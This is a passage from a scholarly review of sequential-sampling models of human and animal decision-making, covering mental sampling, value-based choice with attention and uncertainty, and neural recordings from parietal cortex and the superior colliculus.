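An observer who judged by the number of samples the diner drew, or by the time she took, would overestimate how accurately she had sampled her own belief. If she averages 30 samples, her mean squared error is about 1.03V when the samples are independent, 1.10V when neighboring samples have a correlation of 0.5, and 1.20V at the correlation in the simulations. The model's rule for estimates is less efficient because it uses only the latest sample, which has an error of 2V however many came before it. Under this rule, drawing more samples helps only by moving her away from a bad starting point.

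Dependence affects choices differently. Suppose the diner draws samples that favor the soup over the sandwich 70 per cent of the time, and stops when one lunch leads by 2 samples. With independent samples, she picks the soup 84 per cent of the time and takes 3.4 samples on average, whichever lunch she picks. If neighboring samples correlate at 0.5, she picks the soup 74 per cent of the time and takes 2.5 samples on average, because she reaches the boundary on a run of similar thoughts that repeat much of the same information. She also takes slightly longer to pick the sandwich, at 2.7 samples on average, than the soup, at 2.5.

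In the model, this small difference produces slow errors. Zhu and colleagues compare the effect of dependent samples to that of a drift rate that varies between trials, because a person who happens to start in a favorable region gets a run of good evidence and finishes quickly.

### What the model reproduces, and how well it fits

Zhu and colleagues list 22 known patterns in choices, response times, confidence, estimates and probability judgments, and argue that their model accounts for all of them. They also test the model with each part removed. Without dependence between samples, the model no longer reproduces 7 of the 22 patterns, including slow errors. It also loses 7 when the number of samples for choices is fixed, including the fall in confidence with response time, and 6 without the prior that tempers the sample counts, including fast errors. In the full model, this prior shifts slightly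 toward whichever answer was correct on the previous trial, so the starting point varies, as it does in the standard explanation of fast errors.

In one experiment, people saw between 21 and 30 dots, decided whether there were more or fewer than a comparison number, and then estimated how many there were. Estimates moved toward a comparison of 75.5 and away from one of 25.5. In the model, the sampler starts at the comparison number, so a distant comparison pulls the first few samples toward it. When the comparison is close to the truth, the main effect comes from the stopping rule. A person stops only when most samples lie on one side of the comparison, and reusing those samples moves the estimate away from it.

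The prior also explains why people sometimes judge two events together to be more likely than one of them alone, although this is impossible. Suppose a person believes that one event has a probability of 0.10 and that both together have a probability of 0.08. If the person draws ten samples of the first event, and the prior adds one imaginary sample for it and one against it, the average judgment is 0.17. Both events together are harder to imagine, so the person draws perhaps only four samples of them, and the same prior pulls the average judgment up to 0.22.

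The model is weaker than the list suggests. Zhu and colleagues did not simulate two of the patterns, which involve how the description of an event affects judgments of its probability, because that would have needed further assumptions. For the rest, they reproduce the direction of each effect but not its size. The model is also hard to fit to individual trials, because no formula gives the probability of a response and because it predicts that responses on neighboring trials depend on one another, while most fitting methods assume they are independent.

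Li, Castillo and colleagues (2023), in *Quantitatively fitting the Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler to accuracy and response time data*, set out to compare the model with the drift-diffusion model on a moving-dots task and to learn what it would need to become competitive. In a second test, Spicer, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mental Sampling in Preferential Choice*, adapted the model to choices between options that people value differently. Its predictions matched the choices closely but were less accurate than those of the leading models. For now, the main reason to take the model seriously is that it covers more kinds of response than they do.

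### Imagining and remembering

If people draw samples from their own minds, they should draw more when the samples disagree. Jessica Hamrick and colleagues tested this in 2015 by asking people to predict the path of a moving ball. People took longer to respond when the outcome was more uncertain, which suggests they ran more mental simulations. A rule that continues sampling until one answer has a clear lead predicts this, but so does any process that accumulates evidence to a boundary. The result is therefore stronger evidence for the stopping rule than for what people were sampling.

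Michael Shadlen and Daphna Shohamy proposed in 2016 that choices between familiar goods take time because people retrieve relevant memories one after another. A diner who knows what soup tastes like still has to recall it. Akram Bakkour and colleagues tested the idea in 2019 and found that, in healthy people, activity in the hippocampus, a brain region essential for forming and retrieving memories of events, increased with the time they spent choosing. Patients with damage to the hippocampus took longer to choose than healthy people and chose less consistently. Both results were stronger for choices about value than for perceptual judgments, where the evidence is on the screen. The patients' results suggest that taking more time need not make choices more precise if the samples retrieved from memory are poor.

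Memory can also contribute when evidence is on the screen. *Reliability estimation as a normative principle in dynamic models of decision making* (Khoudary, 2026) models a person who receives about 60 visual samples a second and about 6 from memory, and weights each source by how reliable it seems. When a cue gives a strong hint about the coming picture, the simulated person gathers evidence from memory during the wait and then decides sooner. When the cue is uninformative, the person keeps sampling from memory through the whole wait, but those samples contribute little to the choice. The simulations follow a 2023 finding by Aaron Bornstein and colleagues that people adjust how much they sample from memory depending on how uncertain they are.

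*Generated outcomes in risky choice reveal biased sampling and sequential dependencies* (Spicer, Li and colleagues, 2026) asked people to type out their mental samples, which cannot be observed directly. In two experiments with about 50 people each, participants saw pairs of gambles, such as a certain £3 against an 80 per cent chance of £4. For two minutes per pair, they typed outcomes as if playing each gamble repeatedly, producing about 25 per gamble, and then chose one of the two gambles.

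People typed rare outcomes too often and common ones not often enough. When the stated probability of an outcome rose by 10 percentage points, its share of the typed outcomes rose by only 7 or 8. The first outcome people typed did not show this bias, so someone who draws a single sample might represent the gamble more accurately than someone who draws twenty-five. An outcome's value had no detectable effect on how often people typed it once its probability was taken into account, which is evidence against the idea that people oversample extreme outcomes because they matter more.

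The evidence for dependence between samples was mixed. Participants repeated the same outcome about 6 percentage points less often than independent draws would, but when a gamble had many outcomes they tended to move to a similar one. On average, the typed series showed no more correlation than shuffled versions of the same series, although 25 to 30 per cent of individual series did show some. The typed outcomes may not reflect real thoughts well, because people who try to look random tend to avoid repetition, and typing one outcome every two or three seconds is much slower than thought.

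The best predictor of people's choices was the average utility of the outcomes they had typed, with each extra pound adding less utility than the one before. In the second experiment, people chose both before and after typing outcomes. They took more risks afterward, perhaps because they had imagined too many rare wins. If so, the extra deliberation moved them toward a biased sample.

### Few samples, or noise somewhere else?

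Variable answers do not prove that people sample. A person could calculate the right answer and then make a random error in reporting it, or draw many samples and miscount some of them. Fintan Costello and Paul Watts proposed a model of the second kind in 2014, *probability theory plus noise*. In their model, people judge a probability by counting remembered cases, but have a small chance of miscounting each one. If they miscount one case in seven, then on average they judge an event that never happened to have a probability of one in seven, and their judgments of every probability move toward one half.

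With five samples and one imaginary sample on each side, the Bayesian sampler makes exactly the same average predictions as the other model, but the two differ in how much repeated judgments vary. The table shows their shared averages and the standard deviation each predicts if a person counts five cases in either model.

| Underlying belief | Average judgment, both models | Spread, Bayesian sampler | Spread, miscounting |
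|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.14 | 0 | 0.16 |
| 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.22 |

The Bayesian sampler adjusts the count after noise has entered it, which shrinks the count's variation as well as its average. Someone who believes an event is impossible draws no samples of it and so answers 0.14 every time. With miscounting, the answers would also average 0.14, but they would vary. The variation should therefore disappear before judgments reach 0 or 1 if people sample and adjust, but only at 0 and 1 if they miscount.

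In four experiments, Joakim Sundh and colleagues found in 2021 that the spread of repeated judgments was widest for moderate probabilities and fell to zero before the judgments reached 0 or 1, as the Bayesian sampler predicts. Costello and Watts's model also predicts the widest spread in the middle, but has it reach zero only at 0 and 1.

The spread of judgments also helps to estimate the number of samples. Twenty samples with four imaginary ones on each side would give the same average judgments as five samples with one on each side, but half the spread. This test applies only to probability judgments, and people may draw a different number of samples when they choose. Any extra noise in how they report a number would also widen the spread, so the estimate is best read as a minimum.

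## Choosing between goods whose values are uncertain

An experimenter who shows people moving dots knows which way the dots move, but whether soup is the right lunch depends on what the diner likes. Researchers therefore usually ask people to rate each item first, and make the drift rate depend on the difference between the two ratings. A choice of the lower-rated item counts as an error, and *consistency*, the share of choices that agree with the ratings, replaces accuracy. This treats the ratings as exact, but they aren't. A diner may know precisely how much she likes cheese sandwiches and have only a vague idea how much she likes soup.

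### The best policy when both values are unknown

*Optimal policy for value-based decision-making* (Tajima, Drugowitsch and Pouget, 2016) derives the best way to choose between two such goods instead of assuming a model in advance. The basic problem is the same as in the uncertain-difference model, where each second of deliberation reduces the payoff by c. The best policy is again a drift-diffusion process with narrowing boundaries.

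The overall level of the two values does not affect this policy. If both lunches turn out to be better than the diner thought by the same amount, she gains that amount whether she chooses now or later, so her reason for waiting is unchanged.

Tajima and colleagues then consider a person who makes one choice after another and wants as much reward as possible per unit of time. A second spent on this choice also delays the next one, so the cost of a second rises from c to c + ρ, where ρ is the reward rate:

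ρ = (average reward − c × average decision time) / (average decision time + average wait until the next choice)

In the late-time formula, the required gap is inversely proportional to the cost of time, so adding a ρ equal to c halves it. The boundaries should therefore narrow faster at a good restaurant than at a poor one. A diner at the good restaurant would settle for a less certain choice because another good meal is coming. But many laboratory tasks fix the number of choices and leave the total time open, which removes the extra cost ρ. Tajima and colleagues argue that people who linger over two snacks they like equally may then be behaving sensibly.

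The argument assumes that enjoyment rises in proportion to value. If enjoyment levels off, two excellent lunches differ less in enjoyment than two mediocre ones with the same gap in value, and the drift-diffusion model is no longer optimal. The basic model also predicts that, within one restaurant, the time taken depends only on the difference in value between two dishes. But Lee and Usher (2021), in *Value Certainty in Drift-Diffusion Models of Preferential Choice*, found that people choose faster between items rated 0.9 and 0.8 than between items rated 0.2 and 0.1. *Magnitude-sensitive reaction times reveal non-linear time costs in multi-alternative decision-making* (2022) notes that an optimal decider with two options can show this pattern if delay reduces the reward in proportion to its size, because each second of delay then takes away more when both options are good.

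The pattern could also come from a separate accumulator for each option, since both would speed up when both values are high. In *Value-based decision making via sequential sampling with hierarchical competition and attentional modulation*, Colas (2017) fitted several models to 31 people's choices between foods. Accumulators that inhibit each other did better than a race or a drift-diffusion model. An optimal policy shows how a decider should use her evidence, which may differ from how people actually use it.

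### Looking at one option at a time

A shopper who chooses between two snacks looks back and forth between them. Krajbich, Armel and Rangel (2010), in *Visual fixations and the computation and comparison of value in simple choice*, proposed that the evidence drifts toward whichever item the person is looking at. In their model, now known as the *attentional drift-diffusion model*, the item that she is not looking at counts for only a fraction θ of its value. If positive evidence favors the soup, the drift rate is

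d × (soup − θ × sandwich) while she looks at the soup

d × (θ × soup − sandwich) while she looks at the sandwich

where d sets the overall speed. With θ = 1, it makes no difference where she looks. With θ = 0, she takes account of only one item at a time.

Krajbich and colleagues tested this on 39 Caltech students who had not eaten for three hours. The students rated 70 snacks from −10 to 10, then made 100 choices between two snacks, neither of which they had rated below zero, while a camera tracked their eyes. Afterwards they ate the snack they had chosen on one randomly selected trial. The students picked the higher-rated snack 78 per cent of the time, and chose 211 milliseconds faster for each extra point of difference between the two ratings. Fudenberg and colleagues later used the same data to test for narrowing boundaries.

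The model fitted best with θ = 0.3 and d = 0.2 per second, with the boundaries at plus and minus 1. Suppose the diner rates the soup 5 and the sandwich 8. While she looks at the soup, the evidence drifts toward the soup at 0.52 per second, although she likes the sandwich better. While she looks at the sandwich, it drifts toward the sandwich at 1.3 per second. If she divides her time equally, the evidence drifts toward the sandwich at 0.39 per second on average. If she looks at the soup 71 per cent of the time, the two drifts cancel on average, despite her three-point preference for the sandwich.

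Krajbich and colleagues estimated these values from half of the trials and checked them against the other half. The students usually chose the snack they had looked at last, unless it was much worse. At any given difference in ratings, they more often chose the snack they had looked at longer. A model with θ = 1 predicts neither pattern. The fitted model's advantage over both extremes was statistically significant but small, and the size of the discount is uncertain. When Krajbich and colleagues fitted θ separately for each person, it averaged 0.52 and was below 1 for 35 of the 39 students.

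Three results count against the possibility that people look longer at an item because they already prefer it. The students looked left first 74 per cent of the time, and they were no more likely to start with the snack they had rated higher. The length of a look did not depend on the snack's rating either. Krajbich and colleagues simulated a model in which a growing preference lengthens the looks and looking has no effect on preference. The model could match the link between looking time and choice only by producing too many separate looks.

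They concede that their data cannot settle whether looking at an option makes people more likely to choose it. Experiments that control attention provide better evidence. For example, Tavares, Perona and Rangel (2017), in *The Attentional Drift Diffusion Model of Simple Perceptual Decision-Making*, found that experimentally shifting people's attention during perceptual judgments shifted their choices in the direction the model predicts.

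A long look at one option can make the decider more committed without making her better informed if looking adds a bias, but looking could also bring information. Suppose the diner's prior beliefs about both lunches have a variance of 1, and her samples have a noise variance of 1 per unit of time. If she spends three units looking only at the soup, her estimate of it moves three-quarters of the way from what she expected to its true value, while her estimate of the sandwich doesn't change. If both lunches are better than she expected by 2, her estimate of the soup rises by 1.5 relative to her estimate of the sandwich. If both are worse by 2, it falls by 1.5. Looking longer would then help a good option and hurt a bad one, which experiments have found.

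Callaway, Rangel and Griffiths (2021), in *Fixation patterns in simple choice reflect optimal information sampling*, treat looking at an item as a way to sample its value. Jang, Sharma and Drugowitsch (2021), in *Optimal policy for attention-modulated decisions explains human fixation behavior*, also derive the best policy for a decider whose attention affects her evidence, and apply it to the snack task. The simulated deciders, like the students, chose more consistently and faster when the ratings were further apart. But the simulated response times fell along a curve as the ratings moved apart, rather than in the roughly straight line seen in the students' data.

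### Both options at once, or in turn

Cos, Senel and colleagues (2025), in *The relationship between confidence and gaze-at-nothing oculomotor dynamics during decision-making*, asked whether people weigh two options in parallel or alternate between them. They wanted choices that the pictures alone could not settle, so they asked people odd questions, such as whether they would rather have a nightmare about an evil clown or a witch. In the main version, two images appeared for four seconds, and people could answer only after the images vanished, leaving empty frames. Forty-two people took part in at least one of four versions.

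People kept glancing between the empty frames and tended to choose the image whose frame they had looked at longer. In the main version, they were less confident when they had switched between the frames more often. Slower answers also came with lower confidence; the average correlation was around −0.3 in three versions and weaker in the fourth.

Cos and colleagues compared three accounts of confidence. In the parallel account, evidence depends on the difference between the options wherever the person looks, so confidence depends on the total looking time. In the sequential account, evidence depends on the option being looked at, so confidence depends on how the person divided the time. A hybrid of the two did clearly better than either alone in all four versions. This agrees with a θ between 0 and 1, where the option out of view still contributes evidence, but less than the one being looked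 at.

But the models predicted only the confidence ratings, so the comparison does not show that the hybrid explains the choices. People may also have looked longer at the option they already felt sure about. *Sources of confidence in value-based choice* (2021) suggests that gaze and confidence are also linked because people notice when they have not compared two goods in a balanced way and report lower confidence on those trials.

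### When one option is better known than the other

The attentional model still treats each rating as exact. Lee and Usher drew on four studies in which people rated how much they liked each food and how certain they were of that rating. The studies had 51, 32, 47 and 36 participants, who each made 54, 74, 55 and 200 choices, respectively. (Lee and Usher elsewhere give the total as 191 participants, but these figures add up to 166.) People chose more consistently and faster when they were more certain about both foods, and also when they were more certain about the higher-rated food than about the lower-rated one.

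The obvious way to model uncertainty, as extra noise in the samples, predicts the wrong response times. If the diner draws samples from a vague belief about the soup, the samples should scatter more. A noisier path reaches a boundary sooner, so this model predicts that uncertain people choose faster. The table starts with a decider whose drift rate, noise and boundary are all 1, and shows what happens when uncertainty doubles the variance of the noise or changes something else instead.

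| What greater uncertainty changes | Consistent choices | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 88% | 0.76 |
| Noise variance doubles | 73% | 0.46 |
| Boundary rises by 41% | 94% | 1.26 |
| Both of these | 80% | 0.86 |
| Drift rate falls by 29% | 80% | 0.86 |

People choosing under uncertainty are less consistent and slower, and only the last two rows reproduce both effects. Those rows give identical predictions because only the ratios between drift, noise and boundary matter. The model that only adds noise describes someone who doesn't know that her samples have become less reliable. If she knew, and still wanted to be right 88 per cent of the time, she would raise her boundary to 2 and take 1.52 units of time, twice as long as before.

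Lee and Usher fitted the standard model and versions with each of these changes. A change that depends only on the pair's combined uncertainty cannot explain why it matters which option is the better known. Their last candidate therefore divides each value by its own uncertainty before comparing them:

drift rate = d × (value₁/σ₁ − value₂/σ₂)

Suppose a diner values the soup at 0.8 and the sandwich at 0.6, with an uncertainty σ of 1 for both. The evidence is driven by the difference between the two values after each is divided by its σ, which here is 0.2. If she becomes surer about the soup, so that its σ falls to 0.8, the difference doubles to 0.4. If the sandwich's σ falls to 0.8 instead, the difference shrinks to 0.05, and her choice is slower and less consistent.

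This signal-to-noise version fitted best. Lee and Usher estimated that it described 52 per cent of people, compared with 26 per cent for the standard model. A more flexible version, which allowed uncertainty to have a stronger or weaker effect, did not improve the fit enough to justify its extra parameter. The comparison is more reliable for a group than for an individual. When Lee and Usher simulated choices from each model using people's actual ratings, their method identified the right model 52.5 per cent of the time, compared with the 17 per cent expected by chance. They also fitted only average response times, because nobody had faced the same pair of ratings often enough for them to estimate a full distribution.

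The eLife reviewers of an earlier draft of *Value Certainty in Drift-Diffusion Models of Preferential Choice* called the model in which uncertainty only adds noise a "strawman", since many researchers already think of the drift rate as a signal-to-noise ratio. Lee and Usher replied that this makes sense for brief judgments about a fixed image, but that in choices between goods the samples come from beliefs that differ in precision, so extra noise is the natural starting point. The reply is fair on that point, but the reviewers also asked for a closer look at how uncertainty lowers the drift, and that request is harder to answer.

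Dividing each value by its own uncertainty has odd consequences. If the diner likes two lunches equally, the evidence drifts toward the one she knows better. The drift rate also depends on where the rating scale starts. In the example with a σ of 0.8 for the soup, adding 1 to both values would raise the difference from 0.4 to 0.65. The formula probably summarizes how people behave on these scales well, but it's less convincing as a description of what they compute. In *An uncertainty-based model of the effects of fixation on choice*, Li and Ma (2021) instead add a term to each option's value for how certain the decider is about it. Lee and Usher found that a model of this kind performed well, though not as well as their own.

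### Effort that makes a value more precise

In Lee and Usher's models, the uncertainty about each value stays the same while a person deliberates. Lee and Daunizeau (2021), in *Trading mental effort for confidence in the metacognitive control of value-based decision-making*, propose that people deliberate in order to reduce it. In their model, the diner starts with a quick, vague belief about each lunch. If she invests an amount of effort z, two things happen:

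- The precision of each belief rises from 1/σ₀ to 1/σ₀ + βz, where σ₀ is the initial variance and β measures how well effort works.
- Her estimate of each value shifts by a random amount with variance γz, because she cannot know in advance what she will think of.

More precise beliefs make the decision-maker more confident. Shifts in her two value estimates can narrow or widen the gap between them, but on average they widen it, which also raises her expected confidence. She chooses the amount of effort z that maximizes R times her expected confidence minus αz, where R is the importance of the choice and α is the penalty per unit of effort.

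Suppose that effort works like ordinary sampling and that each unit adds as much precision to each belief as that belief had at the start. If she likes both lunches equally at first, her expected confidence rises from 50 per cent to 75 after one unit, 83 after three and 89 after eight. If she would give up two percentage points of confidence to avoid each unit of effort, she should stop after a little over three units. If instead she starts out 92 per cent sure that she prefers the soup, three units would raise this only to about 94 per cent, which is too small a gain to justify the effort, so she should choose at once.

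The model therefore predicts that people take longer, and feel they have worked harder, when two items seem equally good or their values are vague. They should still be less confident in those choices, as long as effort is only moderately effective. Afterward, their beliefs should be more precise, and they should rate the chosen item higher relative to the other than they did before.

Lee and Daunizeau tested this on 41 people, who rated 148 foods and drew a bar around each rating to show how far it might be off. They then chose between 74 pairs of foods, reported their confidence and effort after each choice, and rated all the foods again. Response time and reported effort fell, and confidence rose, when the ratings were further apart or more certain. People took longer when they would have to eat the food they chose, and chose faster when each second cost them €0.20. Choosing faster did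 not noticeably reduce the effort they reported, so response time is an imperfect measure of effort.

The second ratings also changed as predicted. The gap between the ratings of the chosen and rejected foods widened by 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, and it widened most when the first ratings were close or uncertain. People were slightly more certain of their ratings the second time. When Lee and Daunizeau fitted the model only to response times and reported effort, it predicted confidence and changes in ratings better than chance. It also predicted response times and effort when they fitted it only to confidence and changes in ratings.

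Lee and Daunizeau contrast their model with the drift-diffusion model, in which the values stay fixed and only noise moves the evidence. Their model differs less from those of Fudenberg and of Tajima, in which estimates of value shift and sharpen during deliberation. Those models would also predict changed ratings if people report their current estimates. However, they limit how far an estimate can move, because the variance of its shifts cannot exceed that of the prior belief. In Lee and Daunizeau's model the shifts can grow without limit, though a version in which they level off explained the data no better.

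The original model also has the diner set her effort in advance. In *The online metacognitive control of decisions*, Bénon, Lee and colleagues (2024) let her decide at each moment whether to continue, as her confidence changes. They argue that by monitoring only her confidence, she can do nearly as well as if she knew exactly how her mind computes the values. Their version allows more than one relationship between response time and confidence, whereas earlier optimal models with falling boundaries imply that slower choices always end with less confidence.

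### Did deliberation change the ratings?

Ratings can shift even when people's preferences and knowledge stay the same. Suppose the diner's true liking is 0.6 for the soup and 0.5 for the sandwich, but she carelessly rates them 0.50 and 0.55. She then chooses the soup, because she prefers it, and rates both correctly the second time. The soup's rating minus the sandwich's rises from −0.05 to 0.10. This statistical artifact is largest when the first ratings are close, which is also when the effort model predicts the largest change.

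Lee and Daunizeau accept that the artifact contributes to the widening gap, but give two reasons why it does not fully explain their results. The first is that response times and reported effort predict how far the ratings spread. However, vague preferences could also produce this pattern by making people both slow to choose and careless in their ratings. The second reason is stronger. Their earlier work included a control condition in which people gave both sets of ratings before they chose, so choosing could not have caused the change. The link between close first ratings and a widening gap was weaker in that condition.

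The size of the noise still matters. On 14.5 per cent of choices, people chose against their first ratings and then changed their ratings to match. On about another 12 per cent, they chose against their first ratings and their second ratings did not support the choice. So the second ratings agreed with choices that contradicted the first ratings only a little more than half the time.

The gain in certainty is harder to interpret. It was greatest for the foods people had been least sure about, but Lee and Daunizeau note that regression to the mean probably inflates this pattern, because an unusually low first report tends to be followed by a more typical one. People may also feel surer because they are rating a food for the second time. All 148 foods appeared in a pair, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of choosing from the effect of rating twice.

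Even if the change in ratings is real, it could happen after the choice. According to the older theory of *cognitive dissonance*, people who feel uneasy about a choice later persuade themselves that the chosen item was better all along. Lee and Daunizeau answer that brain activity during the decision predicts how far apart the ratings will move, which suggests that at least part of the change happens before the choice. Both processes may contribute. If much of the change comes afterward, the second ratings overstate how much a person learned by thinking longer.

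## What recordings from the brain show

In the theories covered so far, the accumulated evidence is inferred from choices, response times and ratings. Since the 1990s, neuroscientists have also looked for it directly in the brain, mostly in monkeys. The monkeys judge the direction of moving dots and report it by moving their eyes to one of two targets, as Palmer's observers did.

Many of these recordings come from the *lateral intraparietal area* (LIP), part of the parietal cortex. Many neurons there become active when the monkey is about to look at one particular place, so experimenters put one of the targets in that place. About 200 milliseconds after the dots start to move, the neurons' average firing rate begins to climb if the motion favors that target and to fall if it favors the other. Stronger motion makes it climb faster. Just before the monkey looks at the target, the rate reaches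 about the same level whether the motion was strong or weak, much as accumulated evidence would when it reached a boundary. Neurons in the *middle temporal area* (MT), which respond to visual motion, behave more like a source of samples. Their firing rate jumps when the dots appear, then stays at a level that depends on the strength and direction of the motion.

Huk and Meister (2012) caution in *Neural correlates and neural computations in posterior parietal cortex during perceptual decision-making* that such a match leaves open what the neurons compute.

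### Ramps or steps

A neuron's firing rate can rise smoothly when averaged over many trials even if it jumps abruptly on each one. Suppose a neuron fires 20 times a second until the monkey decides, then jumps to 40. If the jump is equally likely to come at any moment between 200 and 700 milliseconds, the average rises in a straight line over that period. At 450 milliseconds it is 30, a rate at which the neuron never fires. The neuron's firing would reflect the outcome of the decision but not a running total of the evidence.

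*Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex reveal discrete steps during decision-making* (Latimer, Yates and colleagues, 2015) compared two models of 40 LIP neurons whose average activity ramped. In one model, the firing rate on each trial drifted noisily toward a boundary. In the other, it jumped once, up or down, at a random time. The stepping model fitted 31 of the 40 neurons better. There was strong support for stepping in 25 neurons and for ramping in 6. The stepping model also reproduced much better how the variability of firing changed during a trial.

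Shadlen, Kiani and colleagues (2016) argued in a published comment on that study that the comparison was biased. The dots stayed on the screen for 500 to 1,000 milliseconds, but the monkey was no more accurate after longer viewing, so it probably used only 70 to 310 milliseconds of the motion. If that stretch began at a different moment on each trial, a short ramp would appear at an unpredictable time and look much like a step. The stepping model could put its jump anywhere, whereas the ramping model had to start at a fixed time. They also pointed to experiments in which monkeys saw a series of shapes, each worth a certain amount of evidence. LIP neurons changed their rate a little with each shape, which a neuron that jumps only once cannot do.

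Recordings from a single neuron probably contain too little information to settle whether its firing rate ramps or jumps. At 40 spikes a second, a neuron fires about twice in 50 milliseconds, so a short ramp and a jump look almost the same in the recording. *Discrete stepping and nonlinear ramping dynamics underlie spiking* (2019) fitted a more flexible ramping model, which accounted for about as many neurons as the stepping model. But for many neurons, the fitted ramps were so noisy that they differed little from steps.

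Steinemann, Stine and colleagues (2024), in *Direct observation of the neural computations underlying a single decision*, recorded from 54 to 203 LIP neurons at once in two monkeys that answered when they were ready. Combining the neurons gave a usable signal for each decision. This signal wandered up and down, unlike the steady rise seen in averages across trials. Signals from trials with the same motion spread apart over time at about the rate that drift-diffusion predicts.

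Even when the strength and direction of the motion were the same, the higher the signal was, the more likely the monkey was to choose the corresponding target, and the sooner it did so. Steinemann and colleagues found that the signal's earlier values added much less information once they knew its value at 550 milliseconds. A running total should behave this way, because the later total includes the earlier evidence. A plain average of the neurons that responded to the target, 9 to 21 per cent of those recorded, worked nearly as well as a weighted sum of all the recorded neurons.

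These results are strong evidence for gradual accumulation in the group. They don't rule out steps in individual neurons, because a group's activity can rise gradually if each neuron jumps at a different time, as Latimer and colleagues had already noted. The experiments with shapes are better evidence against such steps.

### Silencing the area

A signal can predict a choice without helping to produce it. In *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*, Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016) recorded from both MT and LIP, then silenced each area in turn with the drug muscimol. LIP activity predicted choices much better than MT activity. Given a neuron's activity on two trials with the same motion but opposite choices, an observer could match the trials to the choices 70 per cent of the time from an LIP neuron and 54 per cent from an MT neuron.

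Silencing had the opposite pattern of effects. Silencing the relevant part of MT reduced the monkeys' sensitivity to motion by 68.5 per cent. Silencing LIP reduced it by 3.7 per cent over 21 sessions, which could easily be chance, and did not make the monkeys favor either side. The drug had worked, because when the monkeys were free to look at either of two remembered targets, they chose the one on the affected side about 9 per cent less often.

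Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022), in *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated*, suspected that other neurons had taken over. They silenced about one and a half times as much cortex in four monkeys and looked closely at the first trials. All four monkeys chose the target on the affected side less often in the first 100 trials. In sessions with a clear initial bias, they were right about 60 per cent of the time when that target was correct, and 80 to 100 per cent when the other was. The bias gradually faded and had almost gone after 500 trials, although the neurons were still silent. In three of the monkeys, it was also weaker in later sessions.

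Brain imaging gives this explanation some support. *Combining brain perturbation and neuroimaging in non-human primates*, a review, describes an experiment in which frontal and other areas became more active when monkeys with LIP silenced still chose a target on the affected side. But Katz and colleagues looked for signs of compensation within and across sessions and found none, perhaps because their injections were too small to cause a deficit.

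Jeurissen and colleagues found a consistent bias but no consistent loss of sensitivity. They argue that this is expected because LIP in the other hemisphere still carries evidence for both options. However, a monkey that neglected one side of space would show a similar bias even if LIP did not accumulate evidence. LIP probably contributes to these decisions, but the experiments do not establish that the accumulation happens there.

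### Similar signals in many areas, and the one that ends a decision

Other areas could take over only if they had access to similar information, and many do. *A probabilistic, distributed, recursive mechanism for decision-making in the brain* (2018) lists similar ramping patterns in the frontal cortex and striatum of monkeys and in two areas of the rat cortex. In *Distinct effects of prefrontal and parietal cortex inactivations* (2015), Erlich, Brunton and colleagues silenced those two areas while rats judged sounds. Silencing the frontal area had substantial effects, but silencing the parietal area did not impair the rats' decisions. In *Multiple timescales of sensory-evidence accumulation across the dorsal cortex* (2022), Pinto, Tank and Brody silenced areas from the visual to the motor cortex in mice that judged whether more towers had appeared on their left or right. Silencing different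 areas affected the use of evidence over different spans of time.

If ramps turn up in so many places, finding one in LIP is weak evidence that the accumulation happens there. *Sequential sensory and decision processing in posterior parietal cortex* (2017) argues that the ramps in LIP largely reflect preparation for the eye movement.

One reply is that areas with similar average activity can do different jobs. Stine, Trautmann and colleagues (2023), in *A neural mechanism for terminating decisions*, recorded simultaneously from LIP and the *superior colliculus*, a midbrain structure that receives signals from LIP and helps trigger eye movements. Activity in the two areas looked much alike when averaged over trials, but on single trials LIP activity drifted while the colliculus produced short bursts. A large burst came just before the eye movement, and on about 10 per cent of trials a smaller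 one occurred earlier, without any movement. A brief pulse of extra motion affected LIP for several hundred milliseconds but the colliculus much more briefly, as expected if only LIP retained the evidence.

Stine and colleagues proposed that the colliculus applies the boundary. If so, silencing part of it on one side should raise the amount of evidence needed to choose the corresponding target. When they did this, the monkeys chose that target less often and took about 0.18 seconds longer when they did choose it, although simple eye movements to it slowed by only 0.05 seconds. Their choices also became more sensitive to the motion. In the fitted model, the boundary for that target rose by 32 per cent, compared with 7 per cent after an injection of salt water. LIP activity built up for longer and ended at about 26 spikes a second instead of 21.

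Here a drug, rather than instructions, produced the speed-accuracy trade-off. The fit also required a small bias in the drift rate, so the boundary was not the only parameter that changed. The boundary also seems to be more than a simple level of activity, because the best predictor of an imminent eye movement was a high firing rate in LIP combined with a sudden further rise.

In most of these tasks, the monkey uses one eye movement to report both that it has decided and what it has decided. Zylberberg and Shadlen (2026), in *Behavioral demands organize a decision process into distinct yet coordinated neural representations*, separated the two. Their monkeys first looked at a neutral target to show that they had finished, which removed the dots, and only later looked at a target for one direction or the other. Largely separate groups of LIP neurons represented how close the monkey was to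 stopping and which direction it would choose. From 200 to 300 milliseconds after the motion began, random fluctuations in the direction signal increasingly predicted later fluctuations in the stopping signal. The direction signal built up when the monkey's next eye movement would be to the neutral target, so it cannot merely reflect preparation for that movement, though the monkeys may already have been planning the later one.

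### Confidence and changes of mind in people

In *Evidence accumulation in the pre-supplementary motor area and insula drives confidence*, Goueytes, Stockart and colleagues (2025) studied 24 patients with epilepsy whose doctors had implanted electrodes in their brains before surgery. The patients judged moving dots by moving a mouse to one of two circles, then rated their confidence from 0 to 100. The researchers took the start of the mouse movement as the moment of decision. They counted a change of mind if the mouse later swerved to the other circle, which happened on about 10 per cent of trials. The dots remained visible during the movement, so new evidence kept arriving.

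They fitted a model with two competing totals to the choices and decision times of 15 patients, and took confidence to depend on the gap between the totals. In one version the patient reads this gap at the moment of decision, and in the other up to a second later. The later reading fitted better for 13 of the 15 patients, with an average delay of 0.30 seconds. Patients with longer delays gave confidence ratings that better separated their correct answers from their errors. The comparison is somewhat biased toward the later reading, because that version has an extra free parameter and includes an immediate reading as a special case.

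Of 102 recording sites that responded to the dots, 41 showed activity that rose more steeply before quicker decisions. These sites lay in every region that Goueytes and colleagues examined. In the pre-supplementary motor area, a frontal region, activity was higher when the patient would later report more confidence, but this link was gone by the time the mouse moved. In the insula, deep in a fold of the cortex, the link lasted well beyond the decision. The model produced a pattern similar to the frontal one when accumulation stopped at the decision, and one similar to the insula's when it continued afterward. In both regions, activity before a change of mind resembled activity before an ordinary decision.

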